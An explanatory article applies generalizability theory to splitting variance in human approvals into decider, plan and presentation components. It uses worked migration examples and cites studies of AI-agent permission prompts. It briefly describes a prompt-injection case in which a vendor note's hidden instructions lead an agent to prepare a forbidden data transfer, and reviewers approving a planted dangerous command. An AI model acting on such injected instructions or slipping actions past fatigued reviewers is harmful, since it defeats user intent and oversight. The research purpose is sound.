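# Decomposing variance in human approvals into decider, plan and presentation components

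## What can make two approvals differ?

An approval is a person's yes-or-no decision on a proposed plan or action. Ethics boards approve experiments, credit officers approve loans and journal editors approve papers. More recently, people have begun to approve the actions of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands to other software. A developer can have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent.

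In all these settings, an approval is supposed to give some assurance that the plan is sound. How much assurance it gives depends on what influenced the decision. The decision may reflect the merits of the plan, the habits of the decider (the person who approves or rejects it), or the presentation (the wording, order, length, layout and emphasis used to show the plan). The decider may also have been tired. Decomposing the variance in approvals means working out how much of the difference among decisions comes from each of these influences. The statistical tools for this come mostly from psychology and educational testing, where researchers faced the same problem with exam marks and clinical ratings.

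### Approval as measurement

Those tools carry over because an approval is a kind of measurement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman compared judgment in general to measurement on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Measuring something means assigning it a value on a scale, and in a judgment the measuring instrument is a human mind. In an approval, the decider is the instrument, the plan is the object being measured, and the scale has two values, approve and reject.

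When people can answer only yes or no, a yes to an excellent plan looks the same in the records as a yes to a barely tolerable one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, describes one tool that allows a finer answer by letting the user edit an action before approving it. But the minimal choice is allow or deny, and most of the 15 systems in the survey ask about one command or call at a time.

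A decider's judgments can err consistently in one direction (bias) or scatter around the right answer (noise). Kahneman, as reported by The Conversation, points out that noise only becomes visible in a set of judgments. Anyone who wants to know how reliable an approval is therefore has to collect many and compare them.

### One migration, two descriptions

Suppose an AI agent at an online shop wants to move the customer records to a new database, and needs a manager's permission. The agent could send this request:

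> Upgrade to a faster customer database on Saturday night. Brief 40-minute pause for the shop. Old copy tidied away after seven days.

Or it could send this one:

> The shop will be offline for 40 minutes on Saturday night while the customer records move to a new, faster database. The old copy will be permanently deleted after seven days.

Both texts describe the same plan if the reader takes "tidied away" and "permanently deleted" to mean the same thing, and any serious study needs a rule for deciding whether they do. Suppose one manager approved the first text on Monday and a colleague rejected the second on Thursday. The colleague may be stricter, or may have been put off by the blunter wording. An outage at the shop on Wednesday may also have made everyone more cautious. If the agent had meanwhile cut the seven days to one, the change in the plan could explain the rejection too. Two log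 entries aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

The decider, plan and presentation components all have well-known parallels outside computing. Differences between deciders are the most familiar. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* explains that in sentencing, one judge is tough and another lenient, so their average sentences differ even for the same ten defendants.

Occasion variation is the difference between decisions by the same decider on the same plan in the same presentation. It can be hard to believe in until someone looks for it. The Conversation gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who, given only the print, calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. If the analyst had changed the verdict after hearing about the ballistics evidence, that would not be occasion variation, because the information would have changed too. Approvals of agents' actions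 can vary in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of presentation fairly directly. In the study, 80 volunteers in four groups approved or denied an agent's proposed actions, and two of the groups saw the same facts arranged differently. One group saw a log of events in time order. The other saw the same events with a sentence above the buttons stating what the action would add up to. The log group approved 39 of 120 actions that broke the user's instructions, and the other group approved 29 of 120. After adjustment, the group shown the sentence gave 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent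 interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. This suggests that arrangement has an effect but does not establish it. Each group had only 20 people, and nobody saw both screens, so chance differences between deciders add to the uncertainty about the effect of presentation.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

If an organisation records any statistic about its approvals, it is usually the approval rate. Four offices could each approve 65 percent of the requests they receive.

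In one office, 13 of the 20 managers approve every request and the other seven refuse every request, so the outcome depends on which manager receives it. In a second office, every manager approves requests with soothing descriptions and refuses those with blunt ones, and 65 percent of the descriptions are soothing. A third office approves whatever arrives on a busy day and sends back whatever arrives on a quiet one. Only the managers in a fourth office read the plans, and 65 percent of those plans meet their requirements.

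The four offices have the same approval rate, but a yes means something different in each. To tell the offices apart, someone would have to change one thing at a time, by passing the request to another manager, rewording it, resubmitting it the next week, or altering the plan.

Real figures have the same ambiguity. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. The company takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. That may well be right, but plans may also contain more to object to, the two dialogues look different, and people who ask for plans may already be choosier. The 97 percent approval rate does not prove carelessness by itself, because a flawless reviewer would produce the same rate if three commands in a hundred were dangerous.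 Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

A test with a known right answer can distinguish a flawless reviewer from a careless one. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, 13.6 percent, refused it. They were working in a test environment where their own projects were not at risk, which may have made them more relaxed than they would be at work, but the result is hard to reconcile with careful reading. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. That drop is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the study compared different people at different points rather than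 tracking changes in any one person's attention.

### Main effects, interactions and error

Variance measures how spread out a set of results is. If an office approves everything, its decisions have no variance. With yes-or-no decisions, variance is greatest when half are yes and half are no. A variance component is the part of the variance that comes from one source or combination of sources. In statistics, a facet is a condition that varies between measurements, such as the decider or the presentation.

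A main effect is the average difference a source makes across everything else. If one manager approves eight in ten of a set of requests and a colleague approves five in ten of the same set, the decider has a main effect. If all managers see both the soothing text and the blunt one, and they approve more often with the soothing text, the presentation also has a main effect.

An interaction is an effect of a combination of factors that their separate effects don't explain. Say an engineer approves eight requests in ten when the description is technical and four in ten when it is in plain language, while a finance manager does the reverse. If both see the two styles equally often, each person approves six requests in ten overall, and requests in each style are approved six times in ten. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that neither the decider nor the style matters,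 but knowing both helps a good deal in predicting the answer.

Random error is the variation left over after the analysis accounts for the named sources and their interactions. It includes the effects of anything nobody recorded, as well as variation between occasions unless the study asks the same people again. If each manager sees each version of each plan only once, the analysis cannot separate the three-way interaction of manager, plan and version from inconsistency, because a manager who is put off by one version of one plan looks the same in the data as a manager who was distracted that afternoon.

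Interactions can be large. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe a study of 20 disaster survivors, in which two interviewers each questioned every survivor and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences among survivors made up about 29 percent of the variance. Almost exactly as much came from the combination of survivor and interviewer, because one interviewer drew out more distress from some survivors and the other from different ones. The raters' general severity accounted for about 3 percent. Making the raters more consistent would have left most of the unwanted variance in that study. An approval has a similar structure, with the plan in the survivor's place, the presentation in the interviewer's and the decider in the rater's.

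### The plan, its quality and other people's opinions

Three questions about a set of approvals are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one can hide a problem with another. The first is whether the decisions vary with the plan. The second is whether they vary with the plan's quality, meaning whether it is sound or flawed by a standard set independently of the approval. The third is whether another decider would have made the same decisions.

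Suppose the managers in the earlier office example check only each plan's price. Out of 100 plans, they approve the 65 cheap ones and refuse the 35 expensive ones. Twenty plans are flawed, 13 of them cheap and seven expensive. Every decision depends on the plan, and any two managers would agree on every case. Yet one in five approved plans is flawed, the same proportion as among all 100 plans.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that they are right. In Anthropic's experiment, two testers picked at random would have given the same answer about three times in four, nearly always because both had approved a dangerous command. Conversely, a reviewer who knows security and one who knows accounting may disagree often, but each one's refusals may still be valuable.

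Plan quality can also depend on facts that are missing from the request. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. Because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, a conscientious decider could read the whole request and approve it.

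*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) both treat oversight as signal detection, the task of picking out signs of trouble from everything else on the screen. A reviewer can miss these signs because the interface is poor or time is short, or because they lack attention, motivation or training. Plan quality therefore affects the decision, if at all, only through the presentation and the decider.

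To find out whether approvals depend on a plan's quality, a study needs sound plans as well as flawed ones. An interface could reduce unsafe approvals just by making people refuse everything, so Hossain and colleagues also report approvals of legitimate actions. Volunteers who saw a short conventional prompt approved 110 of 120 legitimate actions and 66 of 120 unsafe ones, so their decisions did vary with quality.

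### Where the methods come from

Older theories of testing divided a score into a true part and a single error term. Shavelson and Webb explain that this was too crude, since a score might have been different with another version of the test, another examiner or another day, and each of those calls for a different remedy. In *Theory of Generalizability*, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) redefined reliability as how well one can generalise from one observation to all the observations that might have taken its place. Most researchers date generalizability theory from the book that the three published with Nanda in 1972, although Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that the research behind it was mostly done in the 1960s.

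The 1972 book describes a score as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". The same is true of the Monday approval of the database migration, because the shop would have accepted an answer from another manager, on another day, to another fair description of the plan. The theory concerns how well the answer the shop got represents all the answers it might have got.

The other set of methods began with Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which introduced a measure of uncertainty that requires only categories and their frequencies. Psychologists in the 1950s adopted it for data with no natural numerical scale, and approvals and rejections are data of this kind. Garner and McGill (1956), in *The Relation Between Information and Variance Analyses*, showed that uncertainty divides into main effects, interactions and error much as variance does, though an interaction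 can appear in one analysis and not the other. The measure can also express, in bits, how much a decision reveals about whether a plan is sound. Its popularity in psychology faded within a couple of decades. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* attributes this partly to researchers' difficulty in quantifying how people perceive uncertainty.

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used generalizability theory to test whether a language model's apparent preferences persist when the prompt format changes. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, in five formats, and found that the preferences mostly did not persist. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6 percent came from the particular combination of model, format and outcome, and 12.4 percent would have carried over to a new format. Three of the eight models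 gave too few usable answers to be included in that calculation.

Hung could split the variance because every model faced every outcome in every format. Garner and McGill had shown that when two causes always occur together, an analysis can measure their combined effect but can't separate their individual effects. If the shop's agent writes soothing requests for small migrations and blunt ones for large migrations, even a million recorded approvals won't show whether managers respond to the size or the tone. To find out, someone has to send out requests for the same migration in both tones.

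## How is the variation split among decider, plan and presentation?

If the online shop sent every manager both the soothing and the blunt version of every migration request, each decider would judge each plan in each presentation, which is called a fully crossed design. An analyst could then work out how much of the variance in decisions comes from the plans, the deciders and the presentations, and how much comes from their combinations.

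### The crossed model

Count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. In the crossed model, a single decision is the overall approval rate plus seven effects and a residual:

> decision = overall rate + plan + decider + presentation + (plan × decider) + (plan × presentation) + (decider × presentation) + (plan × decider × presentation) + residual

The plan effect is one plan's approval rate, averaged over all deciders and presentations, minus the overall rate. Decider and presentation effects are defined the same way. A two-way interaction, such as plan × decider, is one decider's approval rate for one plan minus the overall rate and the two main effects. The three-way interaction is the approval rate in a single cell (one decider, one plan, one presentation) minus the overall rate, the main effects and the two-way interactions. The residual is an actual decision minus the approval rate in its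 cell, and it includes the occasion variation.

In a balanced design these effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. Each of the eight variances is a component, and its share is the component divided by the total.

*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, describes an exam with the same structure, in which 100 people answer four writing prompts and two raters mark every answer. The person is the object of measurement, as the plan is in an approval, and the prompts and raters are the facets.

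### Eight cells, worked through

Suppose two managers, one strict and one lenient, review two data migrations, one sound and one flawed. The flawed one deletes the old customer records before anyone has checked the new copy. Each migration has a plain description and a polished one. The table gives invented probabilities that each manager approves each migration under each description on any one occasion.

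| | Sound, plain | Sound, polished | Flawed, plain | Flawed, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict manager | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lenient manager | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The eight probabilities add up to 5.2, so the overall approval rate is 0.65. The sound plan averages 0.85 and the flawed plan 0.45. Each is 0.20 from the overall rate, so the plan component, which is the average squared distance, is 0.20² = 0.04. The polished versions average 0.75 and the plain ones 0.55. Each is 0.10 from the overall rate, so the presentation component is 0.10² = 0.01. The lenient manager also averages 0.75 and the strict one 0.55, so the decider component is 0.01 too.

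The plan × presentation interaction is the part of the approval rate, averaged over the two managers, that the main effects don't predict. The sound plan in plain words has an average approval rate of 0.80, while the main effects predict 0.65 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.75, a difference of 0.05. The other three combinations of plan and presentation also differ from their predictions by 0.05, in one direction or the other, so the interaction contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance. The same steps give 0.0025 each for plan × decider and decider × presentation. Adding the main effects and these three interactions to the overall mean reproduces all eight probabilities exactly, so the three-way interaction is zero.

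The remaining variance comes from chance within each cell. When a manager approves with probability p, the variance from one occasion to the next is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.09 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. This variance averages 0.16 over the eight cells.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.0400 | 17.6% |
| Decider | 0.0100 | 4.4% |
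| Presentation | 0.0100 | 4.4% |
| Plan × decider | 0.0025 | 1.1% |
| Plan × presentation | 0.0025 | 1.1% |
| Decider × presentation | 0.0025 | 1.1% |
| Plan × decider × presentation | 0 | 0% |
| Chance within cells | 0.1600 | 70.3% |
| Total | 0.2275 | 100% |

The total is also 0.65 × 0.35, the variance of any yes-or-no result that comes out yes 65 percent of the time.

Chance accounts for 70 percent of the variance even though neither manager is especially erratic. A manager who approves the sound plan nine times out of ten still contributes a variance of 0.09 to the average, more than twice the plan component. Single yes-or-no answers are coarse, so the plan's share of their variance is normally low.

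The same table can also yield a much higher figure for the plan's share. The plan accounts for 18 percent of the total variance, but its share rises to 59 percent if the analyst leaves out chance and divides by only the predictable variance (0.0675). Both figures are correct, so a share is hard to interpret unless its author states the denominator.

A small variance component can also hide a large effect in a single cell. The polished description raises the strict manager's approval of the flawed plan from 0.1 to 0.5, which is probably the most alarming fact in the example. Yet the presentation component and its interactions total only 0.015, because a variance component is an average over all the cells, including those where polish made no difference.

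### Two coefficients

The components show where the variation comes from. To find out how reliable the approvals are, the analyst compares the plan component with the error, which can be calculated in two ways.

Relative error includes only what can change the order of the plans when the same people judge all of them in the same presentations. A manager who is equally strict with everything leaves the order alone. Absolute error also includes strictness and flattery that affect every plan equally. With m deciders who each see k presentations of every plan, and one decision per cell:

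> relative error = V(plan × decider)/m + V(plan × presentation)/k + [V(plan × decider × presentation) + V(residual)]/(m × k)
>
> absolute error = relative error + V(decider)/m + V(presentation)/k + V(decider × presentation)/(m × k)

The generalizability coefficient is V(plan) divided by the sum of V(plan) and relative error, where V(plan) is the variance component for plans. The dependability coefficient uses absolute error instead of relative error. As *Beyond classical metrics* explains, the generalizability coefficient counts only errors that affect relative rankings, while the dependability coefficient counts every source of error that influences the observed scores. The dependability coefficient therefore can't be higher than the generalizability coefficient.

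If we treat the values in the table as variance components for all the shop's plans, managers and presentations, then with one decider and one presentation, relative error is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.16 = 0.165, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.04/0.205, or about 0.20. Absolute error is 0.1875, and the dependability coefficient is 0.04/0.2275, or about 0.18. For a single decision, the dependability coefficient equals the plan share.

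A coefficient of 0.20 means that if another manager judged the same plans from another set of descriptions, the two sets of answers would correlate at only about 0.20. According to Hung, the conventional standard is 0.70 for a measurement used in research and 0.80 for one used to decide an individual case.

The right coefficient depends on how the organisation uses the answers. A funder that ranks 50 proposals and pays for the top ten is making relative decisions. A manager who allows or blocks a migration is making an absolute decision, so the dependability coefficient is usually right for approvals.

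The way most offices route requests strengthens the case for the lower figure. Each request goes to whoever is on duty, in whatever words its author chose, so requests differ in decider and presentation as well as in plan. A strict manager then changes how the plans rank, because only some of them go to that manager. NCME makes the same point about exams, where relative and absolute error are equal when each person gets a different sample of questions. For the shop's everyday approvals, both coefficients would be about 0.18.

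### Forecasting other designs

Once the components are known, the analyst can use the same formulas to calculate the coefficients for designs that nobody has tried. In this step, called a decision study, the analyst keeps the components fixed and recalculates the error for different numbers of deciders and presentations.

With five deciders who each see both presentations, the plan × decider component shrinks to 0.0025/5 = 0.0005, the plan × presentation component to 0.0025/2 = 0.00125, and chance to 0.16/10 = 0.016. Relative error is then 0.01775, which raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.20 to 0.69. Absolute error is 0.025, which gives a dependability coefficient of 0.62. The plan component stays at 0.04 because asking more people does not change how much the plans differ.

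| Deciders | Presentations each | Decisions per plan | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Ten decisions about a plan are more dependable when five managers each judge two descriptions of it than when ten managers all read the same description. With one description, adding managers does not reduce the presentation component or the plan × presentation interaction, so it cannot correct for a polished text that misleads everyone in the same way. Even with an unlimited number of managers, dependability would be 0.04/0.0525, or 0.76.

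The shop could also split ten managers into two groups of five and give each group a different description. In the example, this does slightly better (a coefficient of 0.70) than having five managers read both descriptions (0.63), because it averages over the habits of ten people instead of five. It also means that nobody judges the same plan twice.

These forecasts are for the average of the decisions, such as "seven of ten approved". Reducing those ten answers to a majority verdict loses some of the information, and the coefficients no longer apply directly. The formulas also assume that people decide separately. If five managers discuss the request first, their answers may be closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

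A forecast can also require conditions that don't exist. In a study of automatic essay marking, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) calculated which combinations of scoring programs would reach a target, then tried the combinations actually available among 24 programs, because the formulas could give an answer of five variants for a component that had only four. A company with three qualified managers has a similar problem if a decision study shows that it needs 25.

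Gui's results also show that a single coefficient for all cases can mislead. Dependability was 0.88 for the third of essays with the most predictable vocabulary and 0.84 for the third with the least predictable, so the latter needed more scoring programs to reach the same target. This gap is small, but it might well be larger between routine and unusual requests for approval, so the coefficient is worth calculating separately for each.

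### Estimating the components from real decisions

In a real study, the analyst can't observe a probability such as 0.7 and has to estimate the components from counts. Suppose each manager answers each version of each plan on ten separate occasions, and the counts happen to match the probabilities. The strict manager then gives 7, 9, 1 and 5 approvals, and the lenient one gives 9, 9, 5 and 7, for a total of 52 approvals in 80 decisions.

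The classical method starts by calculating a mean square for each source of variation. This is the sum of the squared effects over all 80 decisions, divided by the degrees of freedom, the number of effects that are free to vary. The two plans have one degree of freedom, because once the first plan is 0.20 above the overall rate, the second must be 0.20 below it. The mean square for plans is 80 × 0.04/1 = 3.2. It is 0.8 for deciders, 0.8 for presentations, 0.2 for each two-way interaction and 0 for the three-way interaction. Each of the eight cells has nine degrees of freedom, 72 in all, so the mean square for chance variation within cells is 80 × 0.16/72 = 0.178.

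A mean square is larger than the component it belongs to, because chance and interactions inflate it. If plans had no effect at all, their approval rates would still differ a little, just as two fair coins rarely give exactly the same number of heads. Theory gives the expected value of each mean square as a weighted sum of components, and the analyst solves the equations by subtraction, starting with chance:

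- chance within cells: 0.178
- three-way interaction: (0 − 0.178)/10 = −0.018
- each two-way interaction: (0.2 − 0)/20 = 0.01
- plan: (3.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0)/40 = 0.07
- decider, and likewise presentation: (0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0)/40 = 0.01

Each divisor is the number of decisions behind an effect: 10 for a cell, 20 for a pair such as one plan with one manager, and 40 for a plan.

The estimate for plans is 0.07, although the earlier calculation gave 0.04. The 0.04 describes the spread of these two plans, whereas 0.07 estimates the spread of the wider population they came from. The estimate is higher because two plans picked at random tend to understate how much a population varies. The coefficients in the last two sections use 0.04 as the population's true value, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but two plans can't establish that value. With the estimated components, and zero for the three-way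 interaction, one decider and one presentation would have coefficients of 0.26 and 0.24 instead of 0.20 and 0.18. Gui advises caution about estimates that rest on a single degree of freedom because they are very unstable, so a real study should be larger than this one.

The three-way estimate is negative, which is impossible for a variance, because the counts fall closer to the probabilities than chance would normally allow. Negative estimates are common when a component is small or there is little data. NCME notes that a larger sample may eliminate them and that analysts often set them to zero in later calculations. A zero does not prove that the effect is absent, since the effect was only indistinguishable from noise in this study.

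Maximum likelihood, Bayesian and other methods can also estimate the components. NCME says that they usually agree closely with the mean-square method unless there are negative estimates. Its module demonstrates one of them with lmer, a function for the statistical software R. The simple mean-square equations need a complete and balanced set of answers, so they are difficult to use when a manager skips many of the requests.

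When each combination of decider, plan and presentation gets only one decision, the three-way interaction cannot be separated from pure error. Gui's essay study had one score for each combination of writer, task and the two parts of the scoring program, and the highest-order interaction and pure error together made up 34.1 percent of the variance. The main effects of the scoring programs made up less than half a percent. The programs hardly differed in average severity but disagreed about individual essays, so comparing only their averages would have made them look nearly interchangeable.

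Worse problems arise when a facet has only one condition, which NCME calls "the problem of one". If the shop tests only the polished descriptions in the worked example, the sound plan averages 0.9 and the flawed one 0.6, and the plan share on the yes-or-no scale is 12 percent. With only the plain descriptions, the averages are 0.8 and 0.3 and the plan share is 25 percent. Someone who ran only one of these tests would attribute the result to the managers and the plans, and nothing in the data would show that the descriptions had affected it.

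### Random and fixed facets

So far we have treated the managers and descriptions as samples of those that could have been used. A facet treated this way is called random. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treated writing tasks and raters as random because they wanted their conclusions to hold beyond the tasks and raters in their study. A facet is fixed if only the conditions in the study matter, for example because the shop has two approved templates and will never use another.

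When presentation is treated as fixed, the plan × presentation interaction counts as part of what the approvals are supposed to measure, not as error. In the worked example, with five managers and both templates, this raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.69 to 0.71 and dependability from 0.62 to 0.69. Both increase much more in NCME's writing exam, which has three prompts and two raters. Treating the prompts as fixed there raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 and dependability from 0.68 to 0.86.

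The higher figures come from a narrower claim, and the decisions are no better. If a polished template is treated as fixed and makes one particular risky plan look better than it is, that effect counts as a real property of the plan. This may be acceptable for a form that the organisation wrote and controls. When an AI agent writes a new description for every request, the possible presentations are open-ended, and treating them as anything but random is hard to justify.

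### What a yes-or-no answer changes

If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of the decisions is p(1 − p), where p is the approval rate, regardless of who decides or what the plans are. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the approval rate is 50 percent. It falls to 0.2275 at 65 percent and to 0.0291 at the 97 percent that Anthropic reported for permission prompts. All the components together must fit within this total, so there is almost no variance to split when approval is nearly unanimous.

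A change in the approval rate can therefore look like a change in the deciders. Suppose the odds of approval are always about seven times higher with a lenient manager than with a strict one. If the requests are such that half are approved, the strict manager approves 27 percent and the lenient one 73 percent, and the decider share of the yes-or-no variance is 21 percent. If the requests are mostly harmless and 97 percent are approved, the two managers approve 94.7 and 99.3 percent, and the decider share falls to 1.7 percent. An auditor who compared the two shares might conclude that the managers had come to agree, even though the strict one refuses about seven times as often as the lenient one in the second case.

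The residual also varies from cell to cell. In the worked example, it is 0.09 where a manager approves nine times in ten and 0.25 where the manager approves half the time, but the classical analysis uses one average for all cells. Ark, in *Ordinal generalizability theory using an underlying latent variable framework*, warns that treating categories as continuous scores may bias both the variance components and the coefficients.

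In *Partitioning variation in multilevel models*, Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002) compared several ways of estimating what share of the variance in yes-or-no answers lies between groups of voters. They used survey data from 800 British voters who had said whether they preferred the Conservatives in 1983. Treating the answers as ordinary measurements gave a share of 0.036, close to the 0.034 from two methods designed for such data. But for left-leaning voters, whose predicted probability of preferring the Conservatives was only 0.076, it gave 0.0257, while the other methods gave about 0.010 and 0.011. The ordinary analysis works reasonably well for mid-range probabilities but badly near 0 or 1, where most approval rates seem to be.

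### Observed and latent scales

An alternative is to assume that each decision reflects a continuous leaning towards approval, and that the decider says yes when the leaning passes a threshold. An analysis on this latent scale splits the variance of the leaning. Nobody observes the leaning, so its unit is set by convention. A logit model assumes that chance variation in the leaning follows a logistic distribution with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. A probit model assumes a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Both models keep the residual variance the same for every cell and every approval rate.

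The worked example can be repeated on the logit scale by replacing each probability with the logarithm of its odds (0.9 becomes ln 9, or 2.20). This gives a plan component of 1.21 and a total of 5.30, including a residual of 3.29. The table gives the shares on all three scales.

| Component | Yes-or-no scale | Logit scale | Probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 17.6% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Decider | 4.4% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
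| Presentation | 4.4% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Plan × decider | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Plan × presentation | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Decider × presentation | 1.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Plan × decider × presentation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual | 70.3% | 62.0% | 59.3% |

The plan share is higher on the latent scales because they exclude the information lost when a leaning turns into a yes or no. The relative sizes of the interactions also change. The three two-way interactions are equal on the yes-or-no scale, but on the logit scale decider × presentation is more than twice as large as the others. An increase in probability from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the log odds much more than an increase from 0.50 to 0.55, so an interaction can appear or vanish only because the analyst changed scales. Anyone claiming that polish sways some managers more than others therefore needs to specify the scale.

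Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2010), in *Repeatability for Gaussian and non‐Gaussian data*, distinguished shares of variance on the latent scale from shares on the original scale of the data. In an update, *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017) gave an approximate conversion that keeps the logit components but replaces the residual of 3.29 with 1/(p(1 − p)). This replacement is at least 4, so the share on the original scale is always lower. In their simulated data on beetles of two colours, the share of variance between populations was 22.6 percent on the latent scale and 19.5 percent on the approximate original scale. At a 97 percent approval rate (p = 0.97), the replacement residual would be about 34, and the gap between the two shares would be much wider.

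Simulation avoids the approximation. Following Goldstein and colleagues, an analyst would fit a logit model and estimate how much deciders vary on the latent scale. The analyst would then draw several thousand imaginary deciders from a normal distribution with that variance and convert each one's leaning into a probability of approval, p. The variance of these probabilities is the decider component on the yes-or-no scale, and the average of p(1 − p) is the chance component. Goldstein and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of cases, because the shares vary from case to case. For approvals, that could mean one set of shares for routine commands and another for risky ones.

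A published share of variance can also be converted quickly to the latent scale. *Effects of Genotype by Environment Interaction on Genetic Gain*, a study of fish breeding, does this for survival by multiplying the share by p(1 − p)/z², where z is the height of the normal curve at the point that cuts off a proportion p. The multiplier is about 1.6 at a 50 percent rate and 6.3 at 97 percent. The result can be inaccurate when rates are extreme and people differ a lot. In the example of the two managers, the conversion turns the decider share of 1.7 percent into 11 percent, while the true logit share is 23 percent.

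The right scale depends on the question. The yes-or-no scale suits questions about the recorded decisions, such as how far an organisation can rely on its sign-offs or how many would change with another manager. A migration either runs or doesn't, however close the manager came to the other answer. In genetics, De Villemereuil, Schielzeth and colleagues (2016), in *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models*, likewise find it natural to draw conclusions on the scale where a trait is expressed and selection acts on it. Sample-size calculations based on yes-or-no results also need this scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns medical researchers against putting a latent-scale correlation directly into such a calculation, even though some statistical packages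 report it.

The latent scale is better for comparing people's sensitivities between settings with different approval rates. On that scale, the two managers in the earlier example would be as far apart at 97 percent as at 50. But it assumes that a continuous leaning underlies each yes or no. Goldstein and colleagues think this is reasonable for passing an exam, where a continuous score exists, and less so for a vote or a death. Approvals could be of either kind. A credit officer who computes a risk score and applies a cutoff is close to the exam case, while a manager who refuses anything that deletes data is following a rule and may have no leaning to measure. A careful study would report the shares on both scales and use the yes-or-no figures for any claim about how reliable the sign-offs are.

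### A study with wording as a facet

Hung's August 2026 study of AI preferences applies most of these methods to real data. It measures AI models, not human deciders, but it shows what happens when the way of asking is a facet in a crossed design. Hung presented each of 15 outcomes to each of eight AI models five times in every prompt format, or instrument. One instrument offered a choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict which it would choose. Two offered points at an increasing cost, described in numbers or in words, to see when the model would stop collecting them. The last asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. These formats differ in more than wording, so the study probably shows a larger effect than two descriptions of a database migration would.

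Hung left out three AI models because the mean-square method needs a score in every cell and theirs had gaps. Hermes reached the length limit on nearly a third of its responses. Claude often declined to answer, and gave exactly zero to every scored question about exchange rates. Llama also had missing scores. The main analysis covers only the five models that answered reliably. Refusing is also a response to the wording, so leaving out models that refused could have made the instruments look more or less influential than they are.

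The scores came in different units, so Hung standardised them separately for each combination of AI model and instrument. This removed the main effects of AI model and instrument and their interaction. The study therefore cannot show whether one format draws more favourable answers overall. Of the remaining variance, outcomes accounted for 17.9 percent, instrument × outcome for 29.7 percent, the three-way interaction for 18.6 percent, AI model × outcome for only 2.7 percent and the residual for 31.1 percent.

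The headline figure of 87.6 percent comes from the last two components, AI model × outcome and the three-way interaction. If an AI model has preferences of its own, they should show up in AI model × outcome, the pattern of likes and dislikes that stays the same in every format. The three-way interaction is the part of the pattern that changes with the format. The two variances were 0.0279 and 0.1963 respectively, so the three-way interaction makes up 0.1963/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 87.6 percent, of their sum. It would be a much smaller share of the total variance.

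Noise alone can create the appearance of an interaction, so Hung compared the 87.6 percent with results from 200 artificial data sets of the same size, in which each AI model had one fixed set of preferences across all five instruments. The same calculation should ideally have given zero for these sets, but it gave 27.8 percent on average, less than 36.5 percent in 95 percent of the sets, and 44.2 percent at most. A result of 30 percent could therefore have come from noise alone, but 87.6 percent is well above anything the artificial data produced. The result for the real data also stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 percent when Hung left out single instruments, single AI models or the four outcomes that fitted the formats least well.

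The generalizability coefficient can be calculated from the same components. With five instruments and five repetitions, the error is 0.1963/5 plus the residual of 0.3279 divided by 25, which gives a coefficient of 0.348. With one instrument and one repetition, the coefficient is 0.051. Doubling the instruments from five to ten raises it from 0.348 to 0.516, while doubling the repetitions raises it only to 0.378. Even unlimited repetitions with the same five instruments would raise it only to about 0.42. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repetitions each.

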